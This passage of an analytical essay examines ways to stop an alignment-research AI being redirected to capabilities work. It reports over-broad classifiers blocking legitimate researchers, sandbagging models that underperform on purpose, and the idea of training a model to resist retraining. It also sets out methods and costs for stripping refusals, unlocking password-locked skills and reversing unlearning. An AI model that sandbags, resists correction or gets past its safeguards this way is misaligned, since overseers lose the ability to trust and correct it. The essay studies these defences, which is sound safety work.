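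Other critics saw commercial self-interest. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons, whether safety, competition or both, to stop others from using its models to build frontier models. The system card gives some support to the competitive reading, since one heading calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards". Constantin (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 curbs*, reports that Anthropic meant the measures to keep out Chinese laboratories but that the fiercest reaction came from Western researchers. Nathan Lambert accepted the biology and cybersecurity filters as consistent and within Anthropic's rights, but in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, on his site Interconnects, he called the limit on AI development the damaging part of the safety story. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole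 category of refusals.

The limit may also concentrate power. If AI makes research much faster, a company that keeps the best research model to itself will pull ahead, and outsiders will find it harder to check its work. How much this matters depends on how useful the model is. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it judged that the model was well below its human engineers and had not led to a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress. By November, Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* had cited an estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3. That estimate was for a later, internal model. A larger speedup strengthens the case for keeping a model from careless developers, but it also increases what the owner gains by withholding it.

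Anthropic's argument about careless rivals is not a reason to cut off a university too. As for researchers outside the big companies, Anthropic said the classifiers "narrowly target" frontier development and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. Whether that holds depends on how accurate the classifiers are.

### From classifier to fallback

In the visible version, a classifier estimates how likely each request is to belong to a restricted category. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system withholds the request from the stronger model. In the Claude apps, the latest Opus model answers instead, and the app notifies the user. The API blocks the request by default and gives a reason, but developers can choose to have a weaker model answer. Some other Claude products fall back to another model automatically, and customers cannot change this.

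Checking every request carefully would be expensive. The security company NeuralTrust describes a two-stage system for the cybersecurity safeguards on a later model, Opus 5. A probe, a small and cheap classifier that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and sends suspicious conversations to a trained language model, which checks them more closely. The AI-development safeguard may well work similarly. For example, if a probe flagged 1% of requests and the closer check confirmed 3% of those, the system would block 0.03% of traffic.

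Anthropic put the AI-development safeguard on Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Anthropic запретила Opus 5.5 помогать в разработке LLM* that Opus 5 now answers requests that the safeguard flags, such as writing a kernel (a small program tuned to a particular chip) for certain accelerators. If customers turn off this fallback, the system blocks those requests instead. Opus 5 has no such limit.

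These fallback models are strong. In June, a customer whose request the classifier blocked still got help from Opus 4.8, the model behind Chen and colleagues' automated alignment researchers. By September, the fallback for Opus 5.5 was Opus 5. The safeguard therefore leaves customers, including anyone thinking of redirecting the better model, with a good deal of AI help for capabilities research. It keeps them about one model behind, and the fallback improves over time.

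Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but differ in the safeguards around the model. Anthropic can tighten, loosen or remove these safeguards within days, as it did in June, without training a new model. But they would not apply to a stolen copy. For Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic also used training to limit some skills that could speed up AI development, Playtech reports, so part of the limit on that model is in its weights.

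### Missed requests and false alarms

Lowering the classifier's threshold blocks more forbidden requests but also more permitted ones. When forbidden requests are rare, even a very accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the requests it flags, because nearly all the requests it receives are permitted.

Suppose, for illustration, that customers send a million requests and that 200 of them are really for frontier development. The table compares two settings of a classifier:

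| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of forbidden requests caught | 90% | 60% |
| Share of innocent requests flagged | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Forbidden requests caught | 180 | 120 |
| Forbidden requests missed | 20 | 80 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 15% | about 55% |

The last row comes from this formula:

share of flags that are correct = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

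Here b is the base rate (the share of all requests that are forbidden), c is the catch rate, and f is the share of innocent requests that the classifier flags. At the strict setting, the classifier correctly passes about 99.9% of innocent requests, but about 17 of every 20 requests it flags are innocent.

The lenient setting flags 0.022% of the traffic, close to Anthropic's estimate that the first version would affect 0.03%. That estimate doesn't measure how often the first version would be right, because many combinations of correct and mistaken flags could add up to 0.03%.

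Anthropic said in the system card that it had put the robustness and coverage of its classifiers ahead of their precision so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner, and would improve precision afterwards. Several independent organisations then could not fully test the model, because it refused some of their prompts or the system sent them to Opus 4.8. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench. Since this is a programming benchmark, the cybersecurity classifier is a likelier cause than the one for AI development. Even so, a classifier that looks accurate over all traffic can block every request in one harmless category.

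Anthropic's early data, which Lambert quotes, showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions. That figure would not have reflected the hidden limit, because the limit made answers worse without causing a fallback.

Developers can reduce false alarms. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. The drop could mean fewer mistaken blocks or more missed requests that should have been blocked. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean the drop is mostly due to fewer mistaken blocks, but this is the company's own assessment.

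The average false-alarm rate matters less to alignment researchers than the rate on their own requests, because the average includes users such as novelists, who will probably never set off a classifier for AI development. Suppose 1,000 of the million requests come from alignment researchers who train models, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of these. This group would send 0.1% of the traffic but receive 50 false alarms, about half the total at the lenient setting. If an agent sends 20 such requests in a session and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. In practice, false alarms would probably cluster, so some researchers would never see one while others could hardly work.

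### Where alignment research falls

Going by Anthropic's three examples, most alignment research should not be blocked. Testing a model for deception does not require a new pretraining pipeline or a new chip, and neither does most interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. The short training runs in Chen and colleagues' study are also far from frontier development.

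Safety post-training is harder to distinguish from capabilities research, because it uses much the same code as post-training for ability. If a researcher asks for help with a crash in a reinforcement learning run, the request may not show whether the run rewards honesty or skill at maths. Some alignment research clearly falls within the restricted category. Filtering data and isolating risky knowledge in separate modules both happen before or during pretraining, so anyone outside the company who wants to try them at a realistic scale has to build a pretraining pipeline.

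A complaint from November 2026 suggests that the category may be wider in practice than the examples imply. Shao, a doctoral student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, was generating training examples with a strong open-weight model and had Claude run the process, submitting jobs and analysing the results. He said on X that Anthropic's system had treated this as preparation for training a competitor. By his account, it switched him from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, ended his sessions, and blocked work involving two common kinds of fine-tuning, one using examples with correct answers and the other using rewards.

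Shao is the only source for this story. Anthropic had not commented publicly when iXBT reported it in *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения или дообучения*, so nobody could tell what had triggered the restrictions. It could have been a different safeguard, such as the one against copying a model through its answers. The headline's claim that Anthropic is blocking paying users en masse goes far beyond what one student's complaint can support. If Shao is right about the cause, though, the safeguard affects ordinary fine-tuning and would also affect a good deal of safety post-training.

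A biologist or a security researcher with this problem can apply for an exemption. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program and Cyber Verification Program give approved organisations access to more capable models with fewer restrictions, and Anthropic recently expanded both, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Neither programme is for AI research, and there is no comparable one for alignment researchers, who can only report the mistake. In June, Anthropic told users to send feedback from within its products, or to file an appeal if they used the API, according to a company statement reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. A report may help to correct the classifier later, but until then the researcher has to use the weaker model.

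### Checking who is asking

Some capabilities requests contain nothing that a classifier could detect, however accurate it is. A frontier training run depends on a lot of ordinary engineering, such as cleaning text, scheduling jobs, moving data between machines and debugging crashes. Banks and film studios do the same work, so a single question about such work does not reveal what project it is for, even if the engineer asking is not trying to hide anything.

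*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* tested this weakness for misuse in general. It found that people could get real help towards a forbidden goal through requests that each looked harmless, and recommended defences that track a user's requests over time. Tracking requests might also help alignment researchers, because the rest of a project could show that a suspicious request was innocent. But it requires the developer to keep more customer data, and customers may object. Some testers withheld their own prompts from Fable 5 because of Anthropic's new data retention policy.

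The weakness is less serious when an agent does the whole project. The agent needs access to the goal, the code and the results, so a classifier monitoring it can have access to them too. People who ask the model only isolated questions have to plan the project and combine the answers themselves, so they lose much of the labour saving that an automated researcher would have provided. A classifier can therefore make redirection take more work even where it cannot prevent it.

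*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checking who the user is as well as what the request contains. The dilemma is that the same answer can be harmless or harmful depending on who wants it and why, so a system that checks only content will refuse some legitimate users and help some dangerous ones. A classifier would sort the model's answers into risk categories, and the system would release an answer only if the user had verified credentials that match the category, such as a post at a suitable institution. Anthropic's two verification programmes work on a similar principle.

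Knowing a user's identity helps because the base rate of forbidden requests differs between groups of users. The strict classifier from the example catches 90% of forbidden requests and flags 0.1% of innocent ones. If only one request in 100,000 from the verified staff of an alignment institute were for frontier development, fewer than 1% of the flags on their accounts would be correct, and the developer could reasonably relax the filter for them. In a group of accounts where one request in 100 is for frontier development, about 90% of the flags would be correct, and the strict setting would make sense.

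Such a programme would be harder to run for AI research than for biology. A biology programme can screen applicants by whether they belong to a legitimate laboratory, but the AI developers that Anthropic does not want to accelerate include legitimate companies with qualified staff. These developers are few and well known, so they are easy to list, but the list only works if Anthropic can find out who is really behind an account.

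Credentials also show where people work but not how the answers they get will be used. Safety researchers at a rival developer have a strong claim to an exemption, yet their colleagues could use the same training code to make a model more capable. Anthropic would have to decide which of its competitors' employees count as alignment researchers, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome. A body independent of the developers would be better placed to decide.

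## Fine-tuning away refusals and trained-in limits

The classifiers around a served model are not part of its weights. A developer that wants a limit to hold after the weights are stolen or released has to build it into the model itself, usually through refusal training. For an alignment-research AI, this would mean training it on many requests for capabilities research, each paired with a refusal, until it also refused new ones.

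Anyone who can train the model further can remove its refusals and trained-in limits, and published experiments have rarely needed much data or money to do this. Most of those experiments removed refusals to give dangerous or illegal help. A smaller number restored skills that researchers had deliberately hidden, which is closer to the case of a model that does good research only on alignment problems.

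### Why trained refusals come off easily

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews evidence that language models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards. Refusal training comes later, uses far fewer examples, and rewards the model for declining requests, not for losing knowledge. A model that could plan a pretraining run before refusal training can still plan one afterwards, and it needs some knowledge of pretraining to recognise the requests it should decline.

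Refusal may depend on very few directions in the model's internal activity, which would help explain what refusal training changes. As a model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. A direction is a pattern in which those numbers rise and fall together. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal in safety-trained models. Activity along this direction is high when the model reads a harmful request, and if researchers remove the direction, the model tends to answer such requests.

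In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) removed the refusal direction from Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with ordinary refusal training. The model complied with 13% of the harmful requests on one benchmark before the change and 85% after it. The 85% figure is generous, because they tried up to 96 versions of the change and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. Even so, removing one direction could hardly have such a large effect if refusal were closely tied to everything the model knows.

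Another explanation is that refusal training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. A model writes an answer piece by piece, fitting each word or part of a word to what came before, so a refusal usually follows from an opening apology or statement that the model can't help. If an answer opens cooperatively, the model has learned little that would make it stop. But when Kuo and colleagues made the same Llama model's answers open cooperatively, compliance rose only from 13% to 20%. In a smaller Llama model, with one billion weights, it rose from 15% to 30%.

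The two explanations are compatible, since the direction could be what makes the model open with a refusal. On these figures, the direction matters more but doesn't account for everything. Kuo and colleagues also mapped the internal activity of a small altered model as it responded to requests. In that activity, the harmful requests it answered had come to resemble harmless ones, but so had several it still refused.

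On either explanation, removing a refusal is a much smaller job than teaching a subject. The new training only has to change how the model begins its responses to a certain kind of request, and a few examples may be enough.

### The price of removal

*The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that in 2023, Qi and colleagues compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20 by fine-tuning it on ten specially written examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The same year, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, then Meta's largest open-weight chat model, for under $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. They kept the cost down by training a small add-on instead of all 70 billion weights.

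Those models are long out of date, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that in 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute found safeguards could still be removed in a few minutes with a few dozen examples. Changes this small also tend to go unregulated. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant, and removing refusals takes too little computation to count.

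An easy way to remove refusals is of little use if it ruins the model, so Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, measured both harmfulness and general ability. They applied nine tampering methods to 21 open-weight models with up to about eight billion weights, trying 40 variants of each method on each model. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for specific, convincing compliance. They also tested each model on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam in general knowledge and reasoning, and ruled out any variant that lowered the model's score by more than 10% of its original value.

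At least one tampering method worked on each model. The worst-case harmfulness score was above 0.74 for all 21, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters. Some models had weak safeguards even before tampering. Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64, and reached 0.90 afterwards.

Without the limit on lost ability, the variant that made Qwen3-8B most harmful also cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Someone redirecting a model would therefore have to test several altered versions and keep one that was still capable. This adds little work, since 40 attempts per method were enough for Hossain and colleagues.

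Larger models seem no safer. In early tests, Hossain and colleagues used 64 examples to bring Llama-3-70B-Instruct to a score of 0.93. The same method had brought the 8B version to 0.83. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. These results cover only two larger models, both well short of the frontier.

Several groups have tried to make refusals tamper-resistant. One well-known defence, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and rewards the model for still refusing after them. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. But it also reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score before any attack from about 45% to about 18%, which is too large a loss for the defence to be worth using on an alignment-research AI. Part of the loss came from failing to follow the answer format, but most of it came from wrong answers.

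Hossain and colleagues themselves also applied seven defences to three models, and no defence withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's ability. Kuo and colleagues found that defences against fine-tuning also failed, to varying degrees, against simple methods that involve no fine-tuning.

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a defence can at most make this burdensome. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but Hossain and colleagues note that the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers tested them. The user of a popular open-weight model may not need to do any fine-tuning, because people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

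### Skills that a model hides

A developer could train an alignment-research AI to do capabilities research badly instead of refusing it, using its full skill only on alignment tasks. Deliberate underperformance of this kind is called sandbagging, and researchers study it mainly because a model might do it during safety tests. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simple way to create it for experiments.

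Researchers fine-tuned models with about seven billion weights to answer well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The password let them confirm that the skill was still there. They then tried to recover it without the password on four tasks: writing code, solving maths problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) later used a model ten times larger, Llama-3.3-70B. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had to identify which ones did. The second team classified only one of the five correctly when it could question the models and inspect their internal activity, and two when it could also train them. Yet training on a single correct example of the test task restored both sandbagging models to full performance. Such training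 also improved some honest models, which made it hard to tell which models had been sandbagging. An actor who wants to redirect a model doesn't need to know whether it was sandbagging, as long as training improves its performance.

How much skill came back in the two studies depended on what the researchers used for training:

| Training material | Skill recovered |
|---|---|
| Good answers to the hidden task | Most or all of it, often from one example |
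| Answers from a mediocre model | Part of it, however many examples there are |
| The model's own attempts, marked right or wrong | Most of it on some tasks, if enough attempts succeed |
| Good answers to tasks outside the lock | Little |
| General training against refusals | Little |

There were exceptions to the first row. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred examples for multiple-choice questions, possibly because a one-letter answer teaches the model little. On explaining mistakes in code, good examples never restored the full skill, probably because the model could not imitate them well. Where training did work, training on examples from one area of maths also unlocked the others, and training could unlock skills locked behind other passwords. On two of the four tasks, performance rose slightly when the researchers trained the model on the weak model's own answers, even though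 those answers should have taught it nothing.

Only Taylor and colleagues tried general training against refusals, and it failed because their models gave bad answers instead of openly refusing. Quiet underperformance therefore has one advantage over refusal as a limit, since someone trying only to remove refusals will miss it. That advantage disappears once someone supplies a good example of the work the model has been doing badly.

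Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether a lock is stronger when developers build it in from the start of training. With very small models on an artificial task, removing such a lock took two to four times as many examples as removing one added by fine-tuning, but still not many.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) gives the best explanation of why so few examples suffice. Le and colleagues password-locked eleven open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. As with refusal, the locked and unlocked states differed along a small number of directions in the model's activity. Le and colleagues could reverse the lock without changing any weights, by setting the activity along a few of these directions to the values it has when the model is unlocked. Their measure of success has the same form as PGR in the weak-to-strong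 study, with locked accuracy as the starting level and accuracy with the password as the target.

On multiple-choice questions, they recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden skill, about as much as fine-tuning does. A share above 100% means the model did slightly better than it had with the password.

Unlocking happened abruptly, once activity along the direction passed a threshold. In one small model, this activity was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. As Le and colleagues raised it from −28 to +68, accuracy stayed low for about 60% of the way and then rose steeply. Setting the activity to zero, less than a third of the way, recovered only 26% of the skill. Earlier researchers had concluded that changing a model's internal activity could not unlock it, and Le and colleagues think this was because the changes did not reach the threshold.

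The same structure appeared in models that had learned to sandbag through reinforcement learning, without a password. One of these models answered 85% of questions correctly in ordinary use and 4% when told it was being evaluated. The lack of a password matters for the comparison with an alignment-research AI, because that AI's limit would also depend on the meaning of a request rather than on a secret word.

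To use this method, Le and colleagues had to compare the model's activity in its locked and unlocked states, which is harder without knowing the password. The method recovered coding skill well in models specialised for code, but the recovery was fragile in a general reasoning model, whose writing also became less fluent.

Le and colleagues could not remove one kind of lock at all. It used circuit breaking, which trains a model to divert its internal activity away from a forbidden subject. The model does this each time it processes text, which undid their repairs. Still, one of the defended models in *TamperBench* used circuit breaking to protect its refusals, and its worst-case score was above 0.74, as were those of all the other defended models.

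### From test questions to research projects

None of these studies trained a model to refuse AI research and then tried to undo that training. They dealt with harmful requests, exam questions and short programs, so applying their results to an alignment-research AI needs some justification.

The basic mechanism probably carries over to capabilities research, because a developer would teach a model to refuse to build a pretraining pipeline in much the same way as it teaches a model to refuse help with a weapon. There is no obvious reason why the first refusal would be harder to remove. Le and colleagues found that the direction behind a lock depended on how they had trained the lock and hardly at all on its subject. A direction they had identified with school science questions also recovered hidden knowledge of hazardous topics. If refusals work in the same way, someone who removes a model's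 refusals in general may also remove its refusal to do capabilities research without intending to. But this extrapolates from locks to refusals, and Le and colleagues also found that directions did not transfer between locks made by different methods.

An alignment-research AI may be easier to unlock than the models in these experiments. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that hidden skills in real models could be harder to reach than in theirs, which they had trained specifically to perform well with the password. But an alignment-research AI's research skills would be at least as easy to reach, because it would use them constantly on alignment tasks.

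An alignment-research AI's limit would also be harder to define than a password lock. It is clear whether a prompt contains a password, but the line between alignment and capabilities work is blurred, so a model that has to draw it will sometimes do capabilities work by mistake. An actor can then use that work as a good training example or reward it through reinforcement learning.

Good training examples could be hard to find when the alignment-research AI is far ahead of every other model. Fine-tuning on a mediocre model's answers recovered only part of a hidden skill, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn of the same problem when a model's hidden skills exceed those of the people demonstrating them. An actor could use published research, but no weaker model could supply examples at the alignment-research AI's level. Redirecting the model would also be most valuable when it has such a lead.

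The actor could instead train the model on scores, since many capabilities tasks can be graded by outcome, but this would cost more. In one of the reinforcement learning methods that Greenblatt and colleagues used, the model wrote 32,000 answers. If each answer were a ten-hour attempt at a PostTrainBench task, the training would take 320,000 chip-hours, or $640,000 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. The actor could cut this sharply by using shorter tasks, or by training on middling examples before moving to scores, a combination that often worked faster for Greenblatt and colleagues. Even so, unlocking a model more capable than any available teacher could cost thousands of times more than the $200 that Lermen and colleagues spent.

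Small losses in reliability also accumulate over a research project, which may take an agent hundreds of steps, whereas a benchmark question takes one answer. Suppose a project has 200 steps and fails if any of them fails. An agent that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will finish about 37% of its projects. At 99%, it will finish about 13%. Real agents notice and correct many of their errors, so this example exaggerates the problem. But Hossain and colleagues would have accepted a loss of up to 10% of a model's exam score, and such a loss of ability might do more damage in a long project than in an exam.

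Training on good research could repair some of this damage while removing the limit. Gao and colleagues more than doubled an open-weight model's PostTrainBench score by fine-tuning it on recordings of successful research sessions. Their model had no refusal to remove, so the result doesn't show that such training can improve research ability and remove a limit at the same time. A direct test would train an open-weight research agent to refuse capabilities tasks, undo that training, and compare the agent's PostTrainBench score with its original score.

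A capable model might also resist being retrained. The locks in these experiments follow a simple rule, but Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that underperforms because of its own goals might be harder to unlock, or might adapt to the attempt. A developer could try to give an alignment-research AI such a goal by training it to care about not speeding up capabilities research. This safeguard would need testing before anyone relied on it, and it would also raise a concern, because the developer would have trained a model to work against whoever retrains it.

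### When the developer runs the training

Qi and colleagues removed the protections of GPT-3.5 Turbo through its fine-tuning service, without access to the weights. *MAIAM* notes that Zhan and colleagues also removed a closed model's protections this way. In such cases the provider runs the training, so it has a chance to notice the attempt and withdraw the altered model.

Providers can screen the examples that customers send, but harmful data can get through. Hossain and colleagues describe earlier studies in which harmful training data passed a provider's checks, for instance because it made up only a small part of an otherwise innocent set. Customers can also weaken refusals unintentionally by fine-tuning on harmless data, which contains nothing for a screener to catch. In *TamperBench*, fine-tuning on harmless data left Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an average harmfulness score of 0.35, far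 below the average of 0.85 after malicious training.

Screening for capabilities research would be even harder, for the same reason that single requests are hard for classifiers. Training code and experiment logs look much the same whether they come from a rival developer, a company that wants a better coding assistant or an alignment team.

A provider could learn more by testing the fine-tuned model than by reading the training data. It could give the model the same capabilities requests before and after fine-tuning, and hold back any version that complied noticeably more often. This would catch accidental changes as well as deliberate ones. The test could still miss a model that behaves differently only when a hidden trigger appears in the prompt, a tampering method researchers have demonstrated.

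Some defences that fail on open weights may still be useful when a provider controls fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues tested a weaker attack that used a short training run and only a small share of harmful examples, which is roughly what a customer might get past an attentive provider. When they tuned one defence against this attack, it cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but it cut the score for the base version of Llama-3-8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. On both models, the defence was largely ineffective against the full attack, which anyone with the weights could use.

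A provider can also keep its classifiers running on fine-tuned models, so a customer who had trained away a refusal to do capabilities research would still have to get each request past the classifiers. If the provider decides that these measures are not enough for its best research model, it can stop offering fine-tuning for that model, although alignment researchers who need to adapt it would also lose fine-tuning.

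## Removing capabilities-research skill from the model itself

Fine-tuning removes a trained refusal with little data and computation because the model still has the skill it was trained not to use. If an alignment-research AI had never learned to do capabilities research, or had really lost the ability, anyone redirecting it would have to teach it the skill, which could take far more of both.

Researchers have developed several ways to remove knowledge or skill from a model, and have tested them mostly on dangerous biology. The best test of such a method is how much training it takes to put the skill back. Relearning cost expresses this as a share of the training that the skill took in the first place:

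relearning cost = further training needed to regain the lost score / training that first produced that score

A relearning ratio of 1 means that teaching the model the skill again takes as much training as it did the first time. A ratio close to zero suggests that the method only hid the skill.

### Unlearning

Unlearning starts from a finished model that already has the unwanted knowledge. Much of the research uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published in 2024. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes its biology part as expert-written multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore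 used stricter versions of the test, one of which leaves out every question that three other models could answer from the options alone.

Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, explain how it works. The developer collects examples of what the model should forget and of what it should retain. When the model reads text to forget, training pushes its internal activity in a random direction. When it reads text to retain, training keeps the activity close to what it was in the original model. Training minimises the sum of the two errors:

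total error = distance from the random direction (text to forget) + distance from the original activity (text to retain)

The resulting model processes ordinary text as before but cannot process the forbidden subject coherently. Another method, MaxEnt, works on the model's predictions instead. It trains the model to assign every possible next word the same probability whenever the forbidden subject comes up, so its answers carry no information.

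Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes information from a model or only hides it. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the supposedly lost facts, then asked about other lost facts that could not be inferred from the first group. The models recovered much of the second group, which they could not have done if unlearning had removed the information. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) cites this study as evidence that a few examples can rapidly restore what a model has unlearned.

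Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights on about 16 billion tokens (words or parts of words), including about 40 million from each of four specialised subjects, such as virology. They then used MaxEnt to make the model forget chosen subjects. Fine-tuning it on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens from each forgotten subject reversed most of the unlearning.

text used to relearn a subject = 512 × 1,024 = about 0.52 million tokens

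share of the original text = 0.52 million / 40 million = 1.3%

Relearning took only about 1.3% as much distinct text as the original 40 million tokens. But the fine-tuning could repeat that text up to 200 times, for a total of about 105 million tokens, or 2.6 times the original amount. The true total was probably lower, because training stopped once the model no longer improved. The amount of distinct text matters most to an actor who has little material on the subject, while total training matters most to one who is short of computing power. Neither is much of an obstacle here, since even 105 million tokens is less than 1% of the model's whole training.

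A developer may not be able to tell from a model's behaviour whether unlearning has removed a skill. Lee and colleagues trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same outputs as the English-only one, in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. The same thing happened when one model had learned all four arithmetic operations and the other only addition and subtraction. A model trained to unlearn everything it knows about pretraining could therefore fail every question on the subject and still relearn it quickly.

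### Training for tamper resistance

Some methods try to make the change survive further training. One of them, TAR (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024), protected refusals poorly in *TamperBench*. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparisons because it is expensive and delicate to train. They report that re-evaluations by Qi and colleagues (2024) and Che and colleagues (2025) found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly, made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

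Defences like TAR, which train against simulated attacks, may be weak against different attacks, and anyone with the weights can try many. Claims about these defences also still conflict because researchers test them differently. Hossain and colleagues compared the original tests of four well-known defences, including TAR and circuit breaking, and found no shared standard.

Another approach, latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal activity to bring out the unwanted behaviour and trains the model not to show it despite the disturbance. O'Brien and colleagues combined this with circuit breaking, and the combination resisted difficult prompts about as well as their own method did. But it quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. That text could not have taught the model the missing biology, so the model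 must have known it all along.

Lee and colleagues tested two other defences. One looks for weights that can change slightly without changing the model's behaviour, and the other adds noise to the activity behind the unwanted skill. Both were much less effective against a longer relearning attack of 500 training steps. All these defences are meant to protect a model that has already learned the unwanted subject.

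### Data filtering

O'Brien and colleagues instead trained models from scratch without the unwanted text. They used a larger model to list key terms from 24,453 documents about biological threats, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of these terms. Their stronger filter removed every such document, about 8% of the pretraining data. A weaker version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restore the harmless ones. This two-stage version added less than 1% to the training computation.

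The models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. On one of the stricter tests, the filtered models did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated ability. They then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much training as earlier defences had withstood. The filtered models still resisted this fine-tuning. Fine-tuning them on Wikipedia made no difference, which fits with the knowledge being absent.

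This is the best result for any method tested at that size, but the attack was small compared with the original training. It took about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours, which would cost about $70 at $2 per chip-hour. The relearning cost is hard to state because the filtered models never learned the subject, but the original training gives a rough comparison:

305 million / 550 billion = about 0.06% of all the training text

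The text that the filter removed is a fairer comparison. If the removed documents were of average length, they contained about 47 billion tokens, and the attack used less than 1% of that. Much of the removed text was harmless, so a far smaller, well-chosen selection might be enough to teach the subject. The experiment shows that filtering withstands attack much longer than hiding knowledge does, but not that the missing knowledge would take much data or computing power to teach. Roland and colleagues expect even filtered models to recover partially when an attacker has substantially more of either.

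Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can give a model a search tool could also use the tool directly, so the model may add little. That is more reassuring when a person wants a fact than when an actor wants an agent to do months of work, because finding the papers is a small part of that work.

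O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false information about the subject. This did not suppress the knowledge much, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. They think the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

How well filtering works also depends on what the developer filters and how. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. They conclude that filtering out an entire field of science or engineering can give lasting protection, but filtering out a niche topic or a simple tendency, such as toxicity, does not.

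### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

Filtering requires the developer to decide what to leave out before training begins and to check all the training data. Lee and colleagues found a method that starts from a finished model. They use ordinary unlearning to suppress a skill, then distill the result by training a new, randomly initialized model to imitate its outputs. Any trace of the skill left in the original model's weights has no obvious way to pass to the copy, because the copy learns only from outputs that no longer show the skill. When they fine-tuned the copies on the removed skill, some relearned it almost as slowly as models that had never been trained on it.

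The teacher needs to have lost the unwanted skills and kept the others, because a student distilled from a badly damaged teacher will have much of the same damage. In the arithmetic experiment, the MaxEnt teacher had 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction, the skills it was supposed to keep, and 1.3% on multiplication and division. The RMU teacher had 62% and 6.8%, and distilling it gave a less impressive result.

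Training a new model from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it. They call this Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO):

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

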